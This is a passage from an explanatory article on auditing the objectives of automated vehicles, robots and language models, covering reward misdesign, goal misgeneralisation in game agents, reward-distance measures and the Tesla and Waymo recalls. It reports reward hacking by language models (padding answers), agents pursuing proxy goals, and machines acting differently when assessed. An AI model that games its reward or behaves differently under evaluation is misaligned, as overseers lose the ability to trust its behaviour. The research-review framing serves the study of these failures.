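None of these alarms concerns a change of goal. A spoofed car still has the same objective but has a wrong estimate of its position. A detector may not need a reward function to detect spoofing, because a false position often conflicts with how the car can physically move. *GPS-IDS* (2024) describes a detector built on a physical model of a car's motion and evaluates it on data from a real automated test vehicle. No published study appears to have tested a reward-based detector on the control log of a deployed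 automated vehicle or a physical robot.

### Unusual and wrongly aimed behaviour

Even a detector that never made a statistical mistake would only find behaviour that is unusual, whereas a safety investigator wants to find behaviour that is wrongly aimed:

| | Usual | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Well aimed | Keeping a safe distance | Swerving round a child |
| Wrongly aimed | Every car in the fleet rolls through stop signs | One car speeds up towards a pedestrian |

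The detector flags the right-hand column. The swerve scores badly because it steers hard and leaves the lane. Comparing it with the best available alternative would help, since staying in the lane would have been far worse. But this works only if the recorded scene includes the child and the reward function weights collisions heavily enough.

The test data contain the same confusion. A Porto taxi driver who spends 50 minutes taking a passenger across town has done nothing wrong, and Oh and Iyengar note that not every detour is an anomaly.

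Bad behaviour shared by the whole fleet is the more serious problem, because the detector learns it as normal. If the reward function were fitted to the logs of the imaginary motorway car, the detector would treat the car's weaving as normal and might raise an alarm when it stayed behind a lorry.

Methods that tolerate flaws in the training data do not solve this. In *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*, Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022) learn one reward function for the majority of drivers while identifying those who depart from it, so that a few reckless drivers do not distort the standard. But if most of the fleet has the fault, the method treats the faulty behaviour as the standard and identifies the cars without it as outliers.

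Robot developers sometimes measure how familiar a situation is separately from how well the robot is doing its task. *GUARD* (2026), a method for improving robots' manipulation skills, combines a task reward, which specifies what the robot should accomplish, with an anomaly score that penalizes entering situations unlike its training data. A robot could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

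An anomaly detector can find machines that pursue the wrong objective if it has one that pursues the right objective for comparison. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sets up this task in simulations of traffic control and COVID response. The detector receives a trusted policy and has to decide which other policies are problematic. The researchers chose a small-to-medium network as the trusted policy because, in their experiments, smaller networks did reasonably well on the true objective without exploiting flaws in the written reward. They could check this because they could calculate the true reward in simulation. With a real fleet, someone would first have to establish that the reference car was pursuing the intended objective.

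## Comparing the recovered objective with the intended one

Before an auditor can check whether a car pursues the intended objective, someone has to state that objective clearly. Most people would struggle to put weights on delay, comfort and safety, but they can often say which of two outcomes is worse. An audit can start from such judgements:

1. Write the intended objective as a ranking of outcomes. For example, arriving safely is better than staying parked, which is better than crashing.
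2. Infer a range of reward functions from the control log instead of a single best fit.
3. Find situations in which these functions favour different actions, especially where one of the actions would violate the ranking.
4. Look for those situations in existing logs, or create them in a simulator or on a test track.
5. Reject the reward functions that predicted the wrong action, and compare the remaining ones with the ranking.

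Steps 3 and 4 resemble the experiments that Amin and Singh designed, except that the auditor cares only about differences that affect the ranking. A machine may behave differently when someone is assessing it, so the auditor should include logs from ordinary use.

If the machine violates the ranking, either the written reward doesn't match the intention or the policy departs from the written reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison that helps to distinguish the two. The auditor takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions with the written reward. If the bad version scores higher, the written reward encourages the behaviour. If the good version scores higher, the problem lies in the training, the planner or the machine's model of its surroundings.

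The written reward gives the imaginary motorway car a higher score for weaving than for slowing down, so the reward is at fault. If the car had instead learned to stay in a crowded left lane when moving over would score higher, its policy would have departed from the reward.

### Written rewards that miss the intention

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. They propose eight checks for a reward function:

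| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It rewards a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 publications |
| Order of preference | It ranks two outcomes differently from almost everyone | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| Loopholes | Trained cars earn reward by behaving badly | One mild case |
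| Missing attributes | It ignores a result that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
| Trial and error | Researchers adjusted it until the trained car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 publications |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the lane centre and for always steering straight. One reward function penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms showed that these terms left the best policy unchanged.

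Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions for driving score a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions they could test scored the crash higher, because the reward for getting halfway outweighed the penalty for the collision.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher. Suppose that a written reward pays 10 per kilometre and charges 200 for a crash. A 10-kilometre trip earns 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 200 = −150, and staying parked earns 0. If a fraction p of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

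100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.6

Under this reward function, any car that crashes less than twice for every three successful trips, or less than once every 20 kilometres, should be on the road. The crash penalty would have to be 10 million to require a million kilometres between crashes.

Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a project presented as a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

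Researchers might defend small penalties on the grounds that a learning algorithm facing a huge one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. The review covers published research, so it does not show what companies use in their cars.

Anyone with the written reward can do this arithmetic in a few minutes, but it would be hard to get the same answer from a log. A car that will crash unless it brakes will brake whether the penalty is 200 or 10 million. The two penalties can lead to different behavior when the risk is small. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash reduces the expected reward by 0.002 under the smaller penalty and by 100, the value of the entire trip, under the larger one. To see that difference in a log, the auditor would need the car's own estimate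 of each risk.

### Policies that depart from the written reward

The best-known demonstration of the other kind of failure comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

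When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still dodged the obstacles, so they had kept their skill. This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a machine remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The written reward was not at fault, because the agents would have received it for collecting the coin.

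The experiment follows most of the steps of an audit. The training runs fit at least three goals: reaching the coin, moving right, and reaching the wall. Moving the coin distinguishes the first goal from the other two. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, and the results fit moving right better than reaching the wall. But the agents collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that could not see it would, so "move right" may not fully describe their goal.

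The researchers define misgeneralisation formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its behaviour there looks more like pursuing some goal than following a fixed rule. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal, which amounts to inverse reinforcement learning on the new log. The researchers carried out this calculation only in a small grid world.

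In another of their games, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, as if the keys themselves earned a reward.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. If two things always went together in training, such as an empty road and the left lane, the machine may have learned to pursue either one. An auditor can test for this by creating situations where only one is present.

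Clear cases of goal misgeneralisation in physical robots or road vehicles are hard to find. To establish one, a researcher needs to know the written reward and the training conditions, and an outsider who sees a car fail usually knows neither.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a written reward is available, an auditor can compare it directly with the recovered one. The auditor first has to remove differences in scaling and shaping, because these can make equivalent reward functions look very different. Subtracting one function from the other without this step gives misleading results.

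Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Consider a delivery robot that can wait at its depot, on the pavement or on the road, and can stay put or move to either of the others at each step. The table shows its intended reward and three rewards that an analyst might recover:

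| Reward function | Depot | Pavement | Road | EPIC distance from the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 2 | 1 | 0, plus 3 for entering the road and minus 3 for leaving it | 0 |
| Pavement and road swapped | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Depot and pavement swapped | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first step is to remove the shaping. For a move from s to s′, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, s′) with

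R(s, s′) + γ·(average reward for moves out of s′) − (average reward for moves out of s) − γ·(average reward for all moves)

With no discounting (γ = 1) and all moves weighted equally, going from the depot to the road earns 3 under the shaped reward. The average reward is −1 for moves out of the road, 2 for moves out of the depot and 1 overall, so the corrected reward is 3 − 1 − 2 − 1 = −1. Under the intended reward, the same move earns 0 and all three averages are 1, so the corrected reward is also 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The two corrected rewards are equal for every other move too.

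The next step is to remove differences of scale, which EPIC does by calculating the correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. With the pavement and road swapped, the corrected rewards for going to the depot, pavement and road are 1, −1 and 0, compared with 1, 0 and −1 for the intended reward. Their correlation is 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5. Subtracting the rewards directly would have made the harmless shaped version look further from the intended reward than the swapped version, because their average squared differences from it are 4 and 0.67 respectively.

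Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, the best policy for one also does well on the other. The guarantee holds only if the comparison includes the moves that both policies would make.

By design, EPIC ignores the machine's physics, so it can give weight to moves that could never happen. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures that take the physics into account. A STARC measure first averages each reward over the states that the action could lead to and removes any shaping. It then divides each resulting function by its size and calculates the distance between the two. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Otherwise, it gives an upper and a lower limit on how much reward an auditor could lose, in the worst case, by relying on the wrong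 function.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost reward was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC. The results were worse on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The researchers estimated the distance between its reward and four others, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2:

| Compared with the original reward | Estimated distance |
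|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which can only increase the estimate. For a machine with continuous motion, an auditor could therefore use such distances to rank recovered rewards, but a distance of 0.9 would not show that a reward was wrong.

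Even an exact distance does not show how the two functions differ. Both swapped rewards in the delivery robot example are at distance 0.5 from the intended one. With the depot and pavement swapped, the robot waits on the pavement when it could be in its depot, a nuisance that anyone reading the log would notice. With the pavement and road swapped, it waits in its depot as intended but parks in the road when the depot is closed. Gleave and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show why good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about a reward.

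A STARC distance also depends on the physics, so two rewards that are close on dry roads may be far apart on ice. Both measures need a second reward function for comparison, but the intended objective is usually just a ranking of outcomes. If there is no reliable reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards recovered by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. However, methods that share a wrong assumption about the planner could all recover the same wrong reward.

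### Audits of language models with known answers

Complete audits of robots are scarce, and the closest substitutes in which the true reward is known are audits of language models. Developers often train these models further with a **reward model**, a network that scores responses. Researchers who choose the reward model can check whether an audit recovers it. The auditor usually sees the language model's responses to the same prompts from before and after this training.

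An early example shows why a single recovered reward is not enough. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, then recovered rewards that classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% and 89% accuracy. For the smaller model, they saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these performed about equally well but scored text differently, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits them, but it is a problem for an auditor because only one reward trained the model.

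*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards and updates it in five rounds as data are added. The paper reports that this gives a much narrower distribution than fitting in a single round, with a log volume of −897 instead of −196, but similar accuracy. A narrower distribution means more confidence, but not necessarily a more accurate reward. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same result whether the same data were added in rounds or all at once, so some of the narrowing may come from the paper's approximation.

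They also found that the uncertainty in a response's reward was almost perfectly correlated (0.989) with the response's distance from the training data. This is not very surprising, because when a reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, its uncertainty automatically grows as the features move away from their averages.

Their most useful test was to train the original language model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With rewards from later rounds, it became about as harmless as a model trained on the true reward, and its text stayed fluent. The first reward distinguished toxic from harmless text reasonably well, but its faults became obvious only when a model was trained to maximise it.

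*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The study used 20,000 pairs for each model. Training on the resulting reward cut toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard methods and 4% for the true reward.

It is less clear whether their method got closer to the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version that finds difficult pairs by itself had the smallest STARC distance, but in their results its distances were 0.82 and 0.85, larger than the 0.69 and 0.71 of the standard methods. Only the versions that used the true toxicity labels to find mistakes did better than the standard methods, at 0.63 and 0.67, and a real auditor would not have a complete set of such labels. One of the self-guided versions was nevertheless the best at classifying text,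 so a recovered reward can be the most useful for sorting good behaviour from bad while being among the furthest from the true reward.

The most thorough check is in Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They show a network one response from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and teach it to pick out the first. The score it gives each response is the recovered reward. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, and apart from scale, this score should equal

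log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

So if training makes one response ten times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the first scores 2.3 higher.

They tried this with five known reward models. The recovered reward ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true one 84% to 88% of the time, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, a judge preferred the new model's responses to the original's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. A standard training method that never produces a separate reward function did slightly better on the same test, so doing well on it does not prove that the recovered reward is correct.

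Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model, for example by padding its answers. They split the recovered reward into thousands of features and flagged those that were unusually active in responses known to be hacked. When a hacked response was paired with a normal one, the flagged features identified the hacked one 86% to 91% of the time. But the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

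Language models are easier to audit than cars for several reasons. These studies mostly treat a whole response as a single action, so the auditor doesn't have to model dynamics or guess a discount factor. The auditor can also request thousands of responses to the same prompt, whereas nobody can replay the same moment on a real road. Finally, the auditor can use the version of the model from before training as a baseline.

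Some of the methods should still carry over. If a developer first trains a driving network to copy people and then trains it further on a reward, an auditor could compare the two versions in a simulator. This would show only what the second stage changed, because any fault the network had already learned from human drivers would be in both versions. The auditor could also train a new policy on the recovered reward in a simulator, which might expose a bad reward as clearly as the broken text did.

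### Tesla's rolling stops

Two recalls of road vehicles show how such an audit would compare with simply checking a rule. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars running a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software because they could pass through all-way-stop junctions without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla had designed the cars to do this. They could roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if all of the following held:

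- the driver had enabled the function
- the junction was an all-way stop
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was good enough
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

Tesla had released the function in October 2020. It decided on the recall in January 2022, the day after its second meeting with NHTSA, and the remedy was to disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

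An audit would have correctly flagged the rolling stops, because the ranking would put a full stop above a rolling one, and a reward function fitted to the logs would show that the cars rolled through to save a little time when nobody was near. But a rule check needs only the car's lowest speed before the line, and its results would be more accurate. On a road with a 35 mph limit, the rolling-stop function switched off and the car stopped completely, whereas a reward that trades time against stopping would probably predict another rolling stop.

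The software did what its developers had designed it to do, so this was not goal misgeneralisation. An auditor who had taken the ranking from Tesla's design documents alone would have found nothing wrong. The disagreement was about whose intentions should count. Knox and colleagues point out that a car's reward has to serve passengers, manufacturers, regulators and other road users.

### Waymo and the school buses

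The other recall is harder to explain. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about one of Waymo's driverless cars. CBT News, in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, reported that Texas officials had counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo filed a recall, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles with software from before 5 November.

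According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

A rule check would also find this if the log records the state of the bus's lights. The rule "Never pass a school bus while its lights are flashing" is easy to write and is already law. Searching the whole fleet's logs for violations would not require any theory about the car's goals.

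Reasoning about rewards could help explain the violations. Suppose an auditor suspects that the car's penalty for delay outweighs its penalty for passing a bus. A planner that maximises future reward ignores time already lost, so if waiting was the better choice when the car stopped, it should still be better ten seconds later. A fixed trade-off therefore explains a stop followed by an early start only if something else changed, such as the car's estimate of how much longer the bus would stay. The car might also have lost track of the lights, or another rule might have taken over. The recall report mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, so an auditor would want to check whether those features had made the car try to get out of the bus's way.

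These explanations lead to different predictions. If the car had misread the lights, correcting that reading in a simulator would keep it stationary. If it had started to expect a long wait, it might also set off too early at other long stops, such as railway crossings, which a check for school-bus violations would not reveal. But these predictions come from comparing possible causes, and someone with the software could test them without fitting a reward function to the log.

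An auditor should also repeat the tests after a repair. The recall's cut-off date was 5 November, but CBT News reports that, according to the Austin school district, violations continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December.

A recovered reward might have been more useful in the case of a later Waymo recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, could slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Someone would have had to think of water in advance either way, to write a flood rule for a rule check or to include water depth among the reward's features. But with that feature, an auditor might have used logs of cars driving through puddles to predict that they would also enter deep water, and tested the prediction in a simulator before any car reached a flood.
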